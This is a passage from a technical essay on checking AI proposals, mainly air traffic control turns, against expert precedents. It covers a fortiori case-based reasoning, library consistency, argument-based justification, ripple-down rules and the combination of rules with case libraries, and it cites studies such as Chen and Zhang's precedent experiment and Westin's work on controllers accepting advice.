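Another option is to have a language model pick out the relevant facts from the text, as *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) proposes, and then apply a fixed method of reasoning to them. A reviewer can at least check the extracted facts against the original note, which is hardly possible with several hundred unlabelled numbers.

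### A fortiori reasoning

Distance also leaves out direction. Turns at (9, 12, 6) and (5, 12, 6) are equally far from case A, which controllers accepted, but the first has two miles more separation than case A and the second has two miles less. Lawyers handle such differences by arguing a fortiori that a court that granted a weaker claim should also grant a stronger one.

The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal model of precedent, which van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, develops and applies to data. The model describes situations by dimensions, which are features whose values run from less to more favourable to an outcome. More separation and more time favour accepting a turn, while more aircraft in the sector favour rejecting it. For two situations *F* and *G* and an outcome *s*,

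$$F\le_s G \quad\text{if}\quad F_d\le_s G_d\ \text{ for every dimension } d$$

*F* ≤<sub>s</sub> *G* means that *G* is at least as favourable to *s* as *F* is on every dimension. If this holds and the library contains *F* with the decision *s*, that case supports deciding *G* the same way. An accepted turn supports accepting a new one only if the new turn has at least as much separation, no more aircraft and at least as much time. A rejected turn counts against a new one only if the new turn has no more separation, at least as many aircraft and no more time.

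The table applies this test to three proposals. Where a case has no bearing on a proposal, the table gives every comparison that fails.

| Stored case | (8, 10, 7) | (5.5, 15, 4) | (7, 15, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted (7, 12, 6) | **Supports it:** 8 ≥ 7, 10 ≤ 12, 7 ≥ 6 | No: 5.5 < 7, 15 > 12, 4 < 6 | No: 15 > 12 |
| B, accepted (9, 16, 8) | No: 8 < 9, 7 < 8 | No: 5.5 < 9, 4 < 8 | No: 7 < 9, 7 < 8 |
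| C, rejected (6, 14, 4) | No: 8 > 6, 10 < 14, 7 > 4 | **Opposes it:** 5.5 ≤ 6, 15 ≥ 14, 4 ≤ 4 | No: 7 > 6, 7 > 4 |
| D, rejected (8, 18, 5) | No: 10 < 18, 7 > 5 | No: 15 < 18 | No: 15 < 18, 7 > 5 |

Case A supports the proposal at (8, 10, 7). The proposal at (5.5, 15, 4) passes the five-mile rule, but case C counts against it. Controllers rejected case C even though it had more separation, fewer aircraft and just as much time.

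The library supports neither verdict on (7, 15, 7). The proposal has a minute more than case A but also three more aircraft, and nothing in the four cases shows how controllers would weigh the extra time against the extra aircraft. In the similarity measure, the developers settled that trade-off themselves by choosing the weights. A fortiori reasoning needs no weights, but it leaves more proposals undecided, especially when there are many dimensions, because a single unfavourable difference rules out a precedent.

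Nouwens and colleagues compared the two methods on 7,630 decisions kept out of the library. Copying the decision in the most similar case agreed with the medical experts 91.8 percent of the time, whereas always answering "unfit" would have agreed 51 percent of the time. A fortiori reasoning gave a single answer in only 2,926 of the cases, and was right in 94 percent of those. They also tested a combined model, which used a fortiori reasoning where it gave a single answer and similarity everywhere else. This model agreed with the experts 91.2 percent of the time. It could differ from the similarity model only on those 2,926 cases, so similarity must have been slightly more accurate even there.

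This result weighs heavily against relying on a fortiori reasoning for accuracy. Nouwens and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to contradictions between past decisions in the library. A fortiori reasoning does help a reviewer by giving each verdict a reason that an expert can dispute, such as "controllers rejected a turn that was better than this in every respect".

### Testing a library for consistency

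A library is inconsistent if it contains a case *F* with outcome *s* and a case *G* with the opposite outcome, even though *G* was at least as favourable to *s*:

$$(F,s)\ \text{and}\ (G,\bar s)\ \text{are both in the library, and}\ F\le_s G$$

The four example cases pass this test because controllers never rejected a turn that was at least as good as one they accepted. Of the two rejected turns, C had less separation than either accepted turn, and D had more aircraft than A and less separation than B.

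If the library also contains case E, a rejected turn at (8, 11, 6), it is inconsistent, because E was at least as favourable as A on every dimension. For a new proposal at (7.5, 12, 6), A supports acceptance and E supports rejection. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example with the same structure and concludes that the facts alone leave the answer uncertain. Adding more cases cannot remove the conflict, because in this model a new case never cancels the support an old one gives.

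Van Woerkom measures consistency as the share of cases that do not contradict any case with the opposite outcome. Adding E lowers consistency from 100 to 60 percent, because A and E contradict each other, leaving only three of the five cases without a contradiction. Consistency varies widely across larger datasets.

| Data | What decided the outcome | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending in Florida | Whether the person reoffended within two years | 8% |
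| Fitness to drive, from Nouwens and colleagues | Medical experts | 55% |
| Customers of a fictional phone company | Whether the customer left | 59% or 96% |
| Dutch law on compensation for harm | A formal version of the legal rule | 99% |
| The Florida data, reduced to age and past offences | A simple rule about age and past offences | 100% |

Consistency is close to perfect where a suitable rule determined the outcomes. It is very low for reoffending, which is a behaviour, not a decision based on precedents. A few people with surprising outcomes caused most of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 past offences who did not reoffend. By a fortiori reasoning, nobody with a more favourable record should have reoffended either, but 1,765 people did.

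The fitness-to-drive figure is the most relevant one for a library of expert decisions, and it is not encouraging. But it covers only the 15,843 cases without free-text fields, so a doctor might have had good reasons that the remaining fields did not record.

#### Conflicts that come from the records

A missing dimension can make sensible decisions look contradictory. Van Woerkom proves that a program's scores are fully consistent if it adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score that always rises or always falls as the total increases. The proof assumes that the records contain all the inputs and that each input's direction is correct. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is supposed to work roughly this way, but its raw risk scores in the Florida data were 0 percent consistent. Van Woerkom thinks this is most likely because the data lacked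 some of the program's inputs, such as information about drug problems.

Van Woerkom also proves that grouping input values into broader categories can never raise consistency and may lower it. A centre should therefore record the number of aircraft instead of just "busy" or "quiet". When van Woerkom replaced the raw risk scores in the COMPAS data with scores from 1 to 10, the consistency of the recommended levels of supervision rose from 81 to 100 percent, which should have been impossible by this result. This revealed that the data mixed several scales for converting the raw scores, probably including separate ones for men.

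High consistency does not prove good judgment, since a library in which controllers accepted every turn would score 100 percent. A low score is more informative, because it gives a developer reason to look for missing facts, wrong directions and mistaken decisions before using the library to check anything.

#### Weighing disputed precedents

Some conflicts will remain because experts disagree or make mistakes. Instead of deleting the cases involved, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, give each precedent a score for how well the rest of the library supports it. One version is

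$$\alpha(c)=\frac{n_a}{n_a+n_d}$$

A precedent's score is *n<sub>a</sub>*/(*n<sub>a</sub>* + *n<sub>d</sub>*). Among the cases at least as favourable to the precedent's outcome as the precedent itself, *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number with the same outcome, including the precedent, and *n<sub>d</sub>* is the number with the opposite outcome. After E is added, case A scores 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The version that worked best averages this score with *n<sub>a</sub>* as a share of the whole library, so common cases count for more than obscure ones.

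Peters and colleagues tested the scores on six datasets, five of which were inconsistent. In three of these, the method stopped citing precedents that created conflicts, and in the other two such citations fell from tens of thousands to 16 or fewer. This shows that the method can avoid disputed precedents, but not that the ones it cites instead are right. Because the method prefers common cases, it is also less likely to cite records of rare emergencies.

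### When a dimension changes direction

A fortiori reasoning assumes that each dimension always favours the same outcome. Van Woerkom shows what happens when this is false, using data about a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The pensioner must live less than 50 units of distance away if the spouse is an inpatient, but at least 50 away if the spouse is an outpatient, so a greater distance can count for or against a claim. In a version of the data that contained only distance, type of patient, age and sex, a single rejected claim contradicted every successful one, making them all inconsistent.

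Van Woerkom used two statistical methods to find each dimension's direction. Both gave distance a value close to zero, one slightly positive and the other slightly negative, and the model treated each as a real direction. Even where directions are fixed, the choice of method accounts for the difference between 59 and 96 percent consistency in the phone company data. Nouwens and colleagues had an expert check the directions by hand, but still traced some wrong answers to incorrect directions.

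A similar problem could arise in the aircraft example. More time before the closest approach usually favours a turn, because the controller has longer to carry it out. But if a storm is about to push both aircraft off their routes, a conflict predicted 15 minutes ahead may never happen, and a controller might prefer to wait. A developer could keep separate libraries for stormy and calm conditions. In the benefit example, a better dimension would be how far the pensioner is on the qualifying side of the 50-unit limit. Both solutions require an expert to notice the dependence first, and splitting a library leaves fewer precedents in each part.

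### Justifying a classifier's output with precedents

A proposal such as (7, 15, 7) needs an argument about which differences outweigh others. Prakken and Ratsma's *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* describes a method in which a computer constructs such arguments by playing both sides of a debate. The arguments justify the output of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject".

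1. The defender of the output cites a precedent with the same outcome and as few unfavourable differences as possible. If the classifier accepted (7, 15, 7), the defender could cite A.
2. The challenger points out where the new situation is worse, in this case because there are 15 aircraft instead of 12. The challenger can also cite a precedent with the opposite outcome.
3. The defender replies that something better about the new situation makes up for the difference, such as having seven minutes instead of six. To answer an opposing precedent, the defender argues that such replies remove every relevant difference from the original one.
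4. If the defender can answer every challenge, the winning line of argument becomes the justification.

The choice of precedent can be fairly arbitrary. Case B is also eligible, because it differs unfavourably from the proposal in separation and time but not in the way that A does. On three datasets, Prakken and Ratsma found that decisions had, on average, between 76 and 106 equally good precedents. Van Woerkom reduced these averages to between 2 and 6 by preferring the precedents with the fewest unfavourable differences and, among those, the ones with the most identical values.

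A more serious problem for validation is that the original method lets the defender dismiss a difference without offering anything to compensate for it, so the defender can always justify the output. That may be acceptable in a tool for exploring a classifier's decisions, but a validation check that works this way can't catch bad decisions.

#### Adding expert knowledge

In *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) replace the unexplained replies with rules about which factors can compensate for others. Their example is a classifier that labels violent incidents as terrorism or something else. A high number of casualties suggests terrorism, while a sophisticated weapon suggests a targeted killing. One rule might be that four or more casualties outweigh a sophisticated weapon. An expert could add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons,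 and then an exception to that exception for 30 or more casualties.

Controllers could write similar rules. For instance, one extra minute might make up for three extra aircraft as long as a colleague is free to help. Under that rule, case A would justify the turn at (7, 15, 7), but only when a colleague is available. The rule would add the information that the four cases lack, and other controllers could challenge it.

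Writing enough rules takes a lot of expert time, so Peters and colleagues also generate them from data. A program finds conditions that predict the outcome and measures which features most influence the classifier under each condition. In a test on a database of terrorist incidents, it found 56 stable conditions, which allowed up to 115,192 comparisons between sets of features. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that experts could not realistically inspect them all. Generating rules this way can also make validation circular. If a classifier wrongly treats traffic as unimportant, rules based on its priorities will let other features outweigh traffic too easily, which will help to justify the classifier's mistakes.

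#### One justified outcome, both or neither

In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), Peters, Bex and Prakken used the method itself to make decisions. They allowed a reply only if a rule supported it, so the precedents could justify one outcome, both or neither. The table shows the results with rules that apply only under particular conditions.

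| Data | One outcome | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Phone company customers | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Terrorist incidents | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Reoffending in Florida | 14% | 86% | 0% |

When the precedents justified both outcomes or neither, the program chose the more common outcome. On the reoffending data it was right 67 percent of the time, barely better than always choosing the more common outcome. But in the 14 percent of cases where the precedents justified only one outcome, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a standard machine-learning model on the same cases.

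When the precedents don't settle a case, a checker doesn't need to guess. Peters and colleagues point out that the lack of a justification is itself informative. If two outcomes are justified, the precedents or the rules conflict, and if none is, the library doesn't offer adequate support. Both are good reasons to involve an expert, who will need to look for different things in each situation.

#### A justification is not the model's reason

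None of these methods reveals how the classifier reached its decision. Prakken and Ratsma state that their method, which has no access to the classifier's internal workings, shows only under which assumptions a decision can be justified. Suppose an AI system proposes the turn at (8, 10, 7) because it always turns the aircraft with the lower flight number. Case A supports the turn just as strongly as if the system had based it on the traffic. A reviewer can reasonably approve this turn, but has learned nothing about whether the system will take a busy sector into account in later decisions.

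The justification is even weaker evidence of expert judgment if the precedents come from the classifier itself. Peters and colleagues tried this in 2023 for situations where the original training data are unavailable. The classifier's past outputs contained fewer contradictions than the original data, apparently because it had given unusual cases the more typical outcome. They consider it an advantage that such justifications stay closer to the classifier, but this makes them less useful for checking against expert decisions, because the classifier may have removed exceptions that the experts had good reason to make.

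## Combining past cases with rule checks

A rule check and a case library can give opposite results for the same proposal. A control centre should decide in advance how to resolve such conflicts, because a reviewer who decides afterwards can choose whichever result they prefer.

### The order of work

1. **Apply the hard prohibitions.** If a turn would leave less than five miles between two aircraft, the program rejects it without searching the library.
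2. **Compare the proposal with cases.** The program tests the proposal against the remaining written rules and, separately, retrieves precedents.
3. **Resolve any disagreement.** The reviewer follows a procedure that the centre wrote beforehand.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to connect language models with executable rules, describes two arrangements that could be adapted for this purpose. In "Division by Competence", the model handles only what the rules leave unknown or in conflict. That saves work, but it would defeat the purpose of using past cases here. The turn clearly passes the five-mile rule, so nobody would look at the cases in which controllers refused similar turns.

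"Fail-Safe Union" is a better fit. It checks every proposal against several sources, applies the strictest verdict, and treats a source that returns nothing as a reason for caution. Past cases can then overturn a pass from the rule checks but never a failure. However, this is only safe if a proposal can wait for review, and two converging aircraft keep moving while a reviewer decides. In air traffic control, a controller therefore has to take over the conflict as soon as a proposal is held.

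### What to do with each pair of results

| | Cases support the decision | Cases oppose it | Cases are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules: pass** | Approve | Hold, and ask an expert whether the old objection applies | Refer to an expert |
| **Rules: fail** | Reject if the rule is a hard prohibition; otherwise ask whoever may grant exceptions | Reject | Reject |
| **Rules: unclear** | Approve, and record how the cases settled the unclear point | Reject | Refer to an expert, and store the answer as a new case |

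The three proposals from the previous section all pass the five-mile rule, so only the top row applies to them. The numbers in brackets are the miles of separation, the aircraft in the sector and the minutes to closest approach. The check approves the turn at (8, 10, 7) because case A supports it, and holds the turn at (5.5, 15, 4) because case C counts against it. It refers the turn at (7, 15, 7) because no case in the library supports or counts against it.

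If some precedents support a proposal and others oppose it, the reviewer should treat the cases as opposing it and show both sides to the expert. A search that crashes should not count as finding no relevant precedents. Handschuh and colleagues require a system to distinguish a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgment and a genuine "unknown", because each needs a different response.

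### Which result should prevail

When a proposal passes the rule checks but conflicts with past cases, the cases should prevail for the moment, because they may reflect a problem that no rule covers. They justify holding the proposal but not finally rejecting it, since the controllers may have refused out of habit or for a reason that no longer applies.

When a proposal breaks a hard prohibition and the cases support it, the prohibition should prevail. Such rules usually guard against rare disasters, and a record without a disaster says little about those. Suppose that controllers have allowed *n* turns that left only four miles, and none led to a collision. The highest collision rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95 percent level, is given by

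$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 such turns, *p* is about 1 percent, which would be a catastrophic rate, so the library would look reassuring even if the practice were extremely dangerous.

Ordinary procedures deserve less deference. Suppose a local procedure limits turns to 30 degrees, but controllers regularly make turns of 40 degrees around thunderstorms. An AI system that proposes 40 degrees in a storm breaks the procedure but follows good practice. Someone with the authority to grant exceptions should decide whether to allow the turn, and sign the decision. If the checker granted such exceptions automatically, it would allow any shortcut that became common enough.

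An unclear rule produces a close call, which is a decision that the written rules don't settle. For instance, a rule might forbid turns that a controller "cannot adequately monitor". Past cases should usually take priority here, because they show what controllers have taken "adequately" to mean. But the earlier decisions must have been about monitoring. A turn that controllers accepted in a quiet sector doesn't help to interpret the rule for a busy one.

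### When the same conflict keeps returning

A single conflict between a rule and expert practice may be an accident, but repeated conflicts suggest that one of them is wrong. If masks kept failing in ambulances and staff kept giving mouth-to-mouth ventilation instead, the protocol would need changing. By contrast, a rule requiring the narrowest effective treatment would have correctly prohibited the overprescribing in the MYCIN study.

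A bad rule and a bad habit can both produce a long list of similar conflicts, so counting them isn't enough to tell which is at fault. A centre can learn more by asking whether the experts' reasons concern something the rule fails to cover, whether experts elsewhere do the same, and what happened afterwards. If controllers refuse turns in busy sectors because they lack time to monitor them, the centre probably needs a rule about workload. If their only reason is that they have always done so, the centre should test whether the refusals serve any purpose.

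### Must a reviewer follow the precedents?

A binding precedent determines the verdict rather than only informing it. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested how much this matters in two tasks where people often disagree. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove Reddit comments. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5.

The comments came from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people who frequented these communities. For the toxicity task, they recruited 60 online workers in two groups, those who had only seen toxic posts and those who had also been targeted by them. Each participant judged ten items. Some used written rules, either the communities' published guidelines or a set of instructions for rating toxicity.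 Others used past decisions.

1. A program used text embeddings to retrieve the 15 past items most similar to the new one, along with the decision on each.
2. The participant marked each item as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the marked precedents became the verdict. If there was a tie, the most similar precedent settled it.

Suppose a participant marked six precedents, of which moderators had removed four and kept two. The verdict was "remove", even if the participant would have kept the comment. Chen and Zhang also ran both methods with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in place of people. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using binding precedents instead of rules.

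| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large and fairly consistent, but the human samples were small. The result for people on r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments. If three people judged the batch with each method, as Chen and Zhang planned, a gain of 23.3 points is seven judgments out of 30. The language model's input also included the recorded decision when it assessed whether a case was relevant, so the decision may have influenced which precedents it selected.

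#### Cases shown only as examples

After marking which precedents applied, participants also gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow those precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents beat the rules, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. Reading and marking the relevant cases did not reliably bring participants' own verdicts closer to the group's.

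r/AmItheAsshole showed the opposite pattern. Free verdicts beat the rules by 20 points, a significant difference, while binding precedents did not. Chen and Zhang suggest that written rules and past cases may differ less in this community because its moderators tolerate ambiguous content. That might explain why binding precedents helped so little, but not why the free verdicts did so well.

The evidence for binding precedents is also indirect, because Chen and Zhang report tests of binding precedents and free verdicts against the rules, but not against each other. One method can differ significantly from the rules while the other does not, even when the two methods don't differ significantly from each other. Chen and Zhang could not try free verdicts with the language model, because the precedents would not all fit into the text it could process at once.

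#### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang estimated the effect of retrieving 1, 3, 5 or 10 cases by discarding the precedents that a smaller search would have missed. Accuracy usually rose with more cases and then levelled off. It levelled off at about three cases for one toxicity group and about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at ten for r/Games. With only one or three cases, results were erratic, and for some items none of the retrieved cases had the right decision. No single number worked best everywhere, and the differences between neighbouring numbers were not significant. A centre should therefore tune the number on its own cases and be wary of relying on the closest match alone.

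#### What counted as correct

The right answer in the moderation task was whatever the community's moderators had done. In the toxicity task, it was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. The precedents came from the same sources, so the experiment measured how well past decisions predict other decisions by the same group, not whether any of those decisions were good. If moderators often removed harmless jokes, a method that also removed them would have scored higher than one that left them up.

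This is a reasonable standard for content moderation, because a community is entitled to its own norms. In medicine or air traffic control, binding precedents would reproduce shared mistakes as well as good judgment. Precedents should therefore be less binding in a validation check. A reviewer who wants to approve a turn despite an opposing precedent should have to record a relevant difference, such as a colleague who is free to help. Participants in the experiment could set a case aside without giving a reason.

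A validation check should also differ from the experiment when no precedent applies. If a participant marked none of the 15 cases, the procedure still copied the decision from the most similar one. Moderation requires a decision on every comment, but a validation check should be able to report that no precedent applies. Otherwise, it will present a poor match as expert support.

### Adding exceptions without breaking old decisions

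When experts agree that a rule gives the wrong answer, the rule needs to change, but a change that fixes one case can cause wrong answers in others. Ripple-down rules are a way to make such changes safely. An expert leaves the old rule as it is and adds an exception, stored with the case that prompted it, called the cornerstone case. Later changes must not alter the verdict on any cornerstone case unless an expert agrees that the verdict should change.

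Compton, Cao and Kerr explain that an expert who stated a rule too broadly the first time can't be relied on to do better when correcting it (in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues). The only protection is to test the correction on cases that the old rule handled properly.

In the four invented cases from the previous section, controllers accepted A (7, 12, 6) and B (9, 16, 8) and rejected C (6, 14, 4) and D (8, 18, 5). The starting rule accepts any turn that leaves at least five miles, with A as its cornerstone case.

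The rule wrongly accepts C, so a controller looks for a feature that separates C from A. The controller chooses the time left and adds an exception that rejects turns with less than five minutes. Case A had six minutes, so its verdict stays the same.

The rules still accept D, which had exactly five minutes. The controller proposes another exception that rejects any turn when the sector has 14 or more aircraft. The cornerstone cases A and C keep their correct verdicts, but the new exception would also reject B, which had 16 aircraft and was accepted by controllers. B never prompted a rule, so it is not a cornerstone. A test limited to cornerstones would therefore miss the mistake, while rerunning the whole library catches it. The controller then narrows the exception so it applies only when the sector has at least 14 aircraft and fewer than six minutes are left.

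| Rule | Condition | Verdict | Cornerstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least five miles of separation | Accept | A |
| 2, an exception to rule 1 | Fewer than five minutes | Reject | C |
| 3, an exception to rule 1 | At least 14 aircraft and fewer than six minutes | Reject | D |

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. If controllers later accept a turn with four minutes left in a nearly empty sector, they can attach an exception to rule 2. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a system whose exceptions were nested five levels deep.

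The method's weakness is that it gives a verdict even where the library supports none. For example, the three rules accept the proposal at (7, 15, 7) because no exception covers it. A ripple-down system improves only after someone notices a wrong answer, which may be too late if that answer has already caused an accident. A centre can use the method to maintain its written rules, but should still compare each new proposal with the cases. It should also keep hard prohibitions outside the structure, where no exception can override them.

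Language models can now draft such rules. In one pattern described by Handschuh and colleagues, a program checks stored cases before and after a drafted rule change and lists those that newly pass or fail. A person then decides whether to adopt the change. The model saves the expert some writing, but the protection against mistakes still comes from the stored cases, so a mistake in a situation they don't cover will go unnoticed.

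### How rules and precedents correct each other

Ripple-down rules resemble the way courts develop the law. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, or an ambulance coming to help someone with a heart attack. Adding definitions only creates more terms to define. Hart argued that judges should apply the settled core of a rule as written and use discretion at its edges. Each decision at the edge becomes a precedent, and together the precedents establish what the rule means.

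Cases need rules just as much. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo recounts Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat in church to teach his son to do the same. The son can't tell from the example alone which parts of his father's behaviour to copy. Similarly, without some principle, such as that a controller must be able to monitor every turn, a reviewer can't tell whether a controller refused a request because of the traffic or the time of day.

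Precedents can also expose a principle that is too broad. Cass Sunstein, for instance, argues that *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 ruling in which the US Supreme Court allowed forced sterilisation, relied on a very general idea of public welfare without testing it against narrower principles that could also explain the earlier cases. Courts sometimes replace a rule, too. The Supreme Court once allowed the government to restrict speech that posed a "clear and present danger", but later required "imminent lawless action".

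Caputo proposes that people who help choose principles for an AI system should also judge examples of those principles in use. Members of the public, not experts, would work out which differences between cases matter. That suits questions about values, but controllers are better placed to judge whether four minutes is enough time for a turn.

Caputo acknowledges that the approach still needs empirical testing. Chen and Zhang's experiment doesn't provide that test, because it compared rules with cases and gave nobody both. There is therefore less evidence that cases improve decisions made under rules than that cases can outperform rules at predicting a group's decisions.

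### Checking predicted court judgments

*Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) combines rules and cases in one formal system, which is intended to help validate AI predictions of court judgments. Many models of precedent link the facts of a case directly to its outcome, but this system also represents the reasoning in between.

The lower layer describes each past case as a set of facts, a set of rules and a priority order for conflicting rules. For example, one rule may oblige a defendant to pay if a contract is valid, while another permits the defendant not to pay if the contract is void and the parties acted in good faith. The system derives the obligations, permissions and verdict from these facts, rules and priorities. It also finds a smallest set of reasoning steps that supports the verdict, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*.

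The upper layer handles a new situation.

1. It applies each past case's rules to the new facts and counts how many of the resulting conclusions match those of the past case. Some legal conclusions must match, as well as factual ones.
2. It selects the most similar cases.
3. If these point to different verdicts, it follows the case with higher priority, for instance one decided by a higher court.
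4. If no priority settles the conflict, the situation stays undecided.

A reviewer can compare an AI system's prediction with the derived verdict and inspect the cases behind that verdict. The system that derives the verdict tolerates contradictory and incomplete case libraries, and it leaves conflicts undecided, which is right for a validation check. Its measure of similarity is also promising for expert decisions, because two turns would count as similar when the same procedures apply to them for the same reasons, not just when their numbers are close.

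Rotolo and colleagues have not yet tested the system on real legal data. Somebody would have to write out the rules behind every case, which is hard when experts leave much of their reasoning unsaid. Air traffic control also has no hierarchy of courts to settle conflicts between past decisions. A centre could rank a panel's decision above an individual's, and a recent decision above one made under old procedures, but the centre itself would have to justify that ranking.

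### The case for using rules alone

The best argument against using past cases is that written rules let people know in advance what the check will allow. A developer can read the five-mile rule and design a system to satisfy it. With a case library, the verdict can change when someone adds a case or retrieves ten cases instead of five. Rules also give equivalent proposals the same verdict, whereas a verdict from cases may depend on which controllers' decisions were recorded. And an auditor can confirm a rule's verdict by comparing two numbers, without judging whether an old case was relevant.

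These advantages hold for precise rules but shrink when a rule needs interpretation. The language models that disagreed about Anthropic's principles were all applying the same text. Precedents can make rules that need interpretation more predictable. Applying the same wording to every case also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A rule that ignores workload treats a turn in a quiet sector the same as a turn in an overloaded one, although controllers see an important difference. An auditor can easily confirm that a decision passed a rule check, but the pass may not show whether the decision was sensible.

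A centre that checks decisions against past cases can keep much of what makes rules attractive. It can date and number each version of the case library, fix the retrieval settings, and store the precedents behind every verdict, so that an auditor can repeat the check later. When a conflict recurs and experts agree on its cause, the centre can write a new rule, which makes the next such decision predictable without a search.

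The argument for using rules alone is strongest when a verdict leads to punishment. Holding a turn so that a controller can look at it takes little time, so an unwritten objection is reason enough to hold it. But it would be unfair to fine a supplier because its system did not follow a pattern in a library the supplier had never seen. For penalties, a centre should rely on rules it published beforehand.

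## Judging a decision that no expert case supports

When the check refers a proposal to an expert because no past case supports it, the expert needs to know why none does. Suppose the check reports a mismatch score, the share of the 20 nearest cases in which controllers did something other than what the AI system proposes. A score of 100 percent may mean that controllers always handle such conflicts differently, or that the library holds nothing like the new conflict, so the 20 nearest cases are irrelevant. A score of 50 percent may mean only that controllers are evenly divided.

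### Three kinds of mismatch

| Finding | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is new | The nearest case is much farther away than stored cases usually are from each other | Gather cases |
| The situation is familiar but the action is not | Close cases exist, and experts agreed on something else | Ask for reasons and evidence |
| The experts are split | Experts who judge the same situation separately choose differently | Accept either course |

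A test of whether a situation is new should ignore the proposed action. With equal weights, each of the four example cases is between 1.17 and 1.42 from its nearest neighbour. If the AI proposes a turn at (7, 30, 6), with seven miles of separation, 30 aircraft in the sector and six minutes to closest approach, the situation is 2.58 from its nearest case. No controller in the library faced a sector nearly that busy. With a larger library, a centre could call a situation new if it is farther from its nearest case than 95 percent of stored cases are from theirs.

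The library may not be enough to judge a decision, even one that is close to a past case. For example, the turn at (7, 15, 7) is close to case A, but the four cases do not show whether it is acceptable. More cases are needed here too, and a panel could supply them by judging a few variations.

Suppose that controllers resolved 20 similar conflicts by having an aircraft descend, but the AI system proposes slowing one down. No controller refused to slow an aircraft, so the cases are weak evidence against doing so. By the formula used earlier for collisions, controllers might still choose to slow an aircraft in up to 14 percent of such conflicts. The reviewer should ask the developers what slowing the aircraft is meant to achieve and how it performed in simulations.

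Controllers may appear to disagree in the records only because the records omit a fact, such as whether a colleague was free to watch the turned aircraft. To check, a centre can show several controllers the same situation separately, and again a few weeks later. If each controller makes the same choice both times but their choices differ from each other, the disagreement is real. Even then, the centre should accept either course only if the controllers who prefer one would tolerate the other. If half of them think a turn is dangerous, their disagreement is a reason for caution.

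### What controllers accept

Asking an expert whether they would accept an unusual action is a poor guide to whether the action is correct, though it is the quickest way to judge it. The reason comes from experiments on strategic conformance, which is the match between a system's solution and the controller's own way of solving the problem.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes a simulation with 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland. They first resolved conflicts by hand in short scenarios. About three weeks later, they faced the same conflicts with advice that they believed came from an automated system. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but workable one. Westin rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers reported not recognising their own solutions.

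| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standardised, average 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25 percent. They also rejected 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions, all of which were workable, so one controller's refusal is not enough to show that a solution is bad.

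A controller's acceptance of advice is not much better as evidence. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0 percent in light traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a controller's approval is weakest as evidence when the sector is busy, which is when the refused turns in the invented example were most likely to cause trouble.

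The exact percentages may not apply to real control rooms. The controllers averaged only 2.5 years' experience, the simulation ran at four times normal speed, and nobody could change an aircraft's altitude. But these conditions were the same for both kinds of advice, so they do not explain why controllers preferred their own solutions.

Westin then looked for reasons why controllers had rejected their own solutions. In one follow-up, five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a person or a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but the label had no clear effect on what they did. This is some evidence against a general dislike of automation as the reason, though five people is a very small sample.

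Analysing the solutions that controllers had produced by hand was more helpful. Individual controllers were consistent about the overall strategy, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of the other or behind it, but not about details such as the exact heading. Controllers also disagreed with each other about how to solve the conflicts. A checker should therefore compare strategies before it compares headings. Otherwise, it may flag a solution for differing from the one the same controller produced last month.

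#### Personalised advice and explanations

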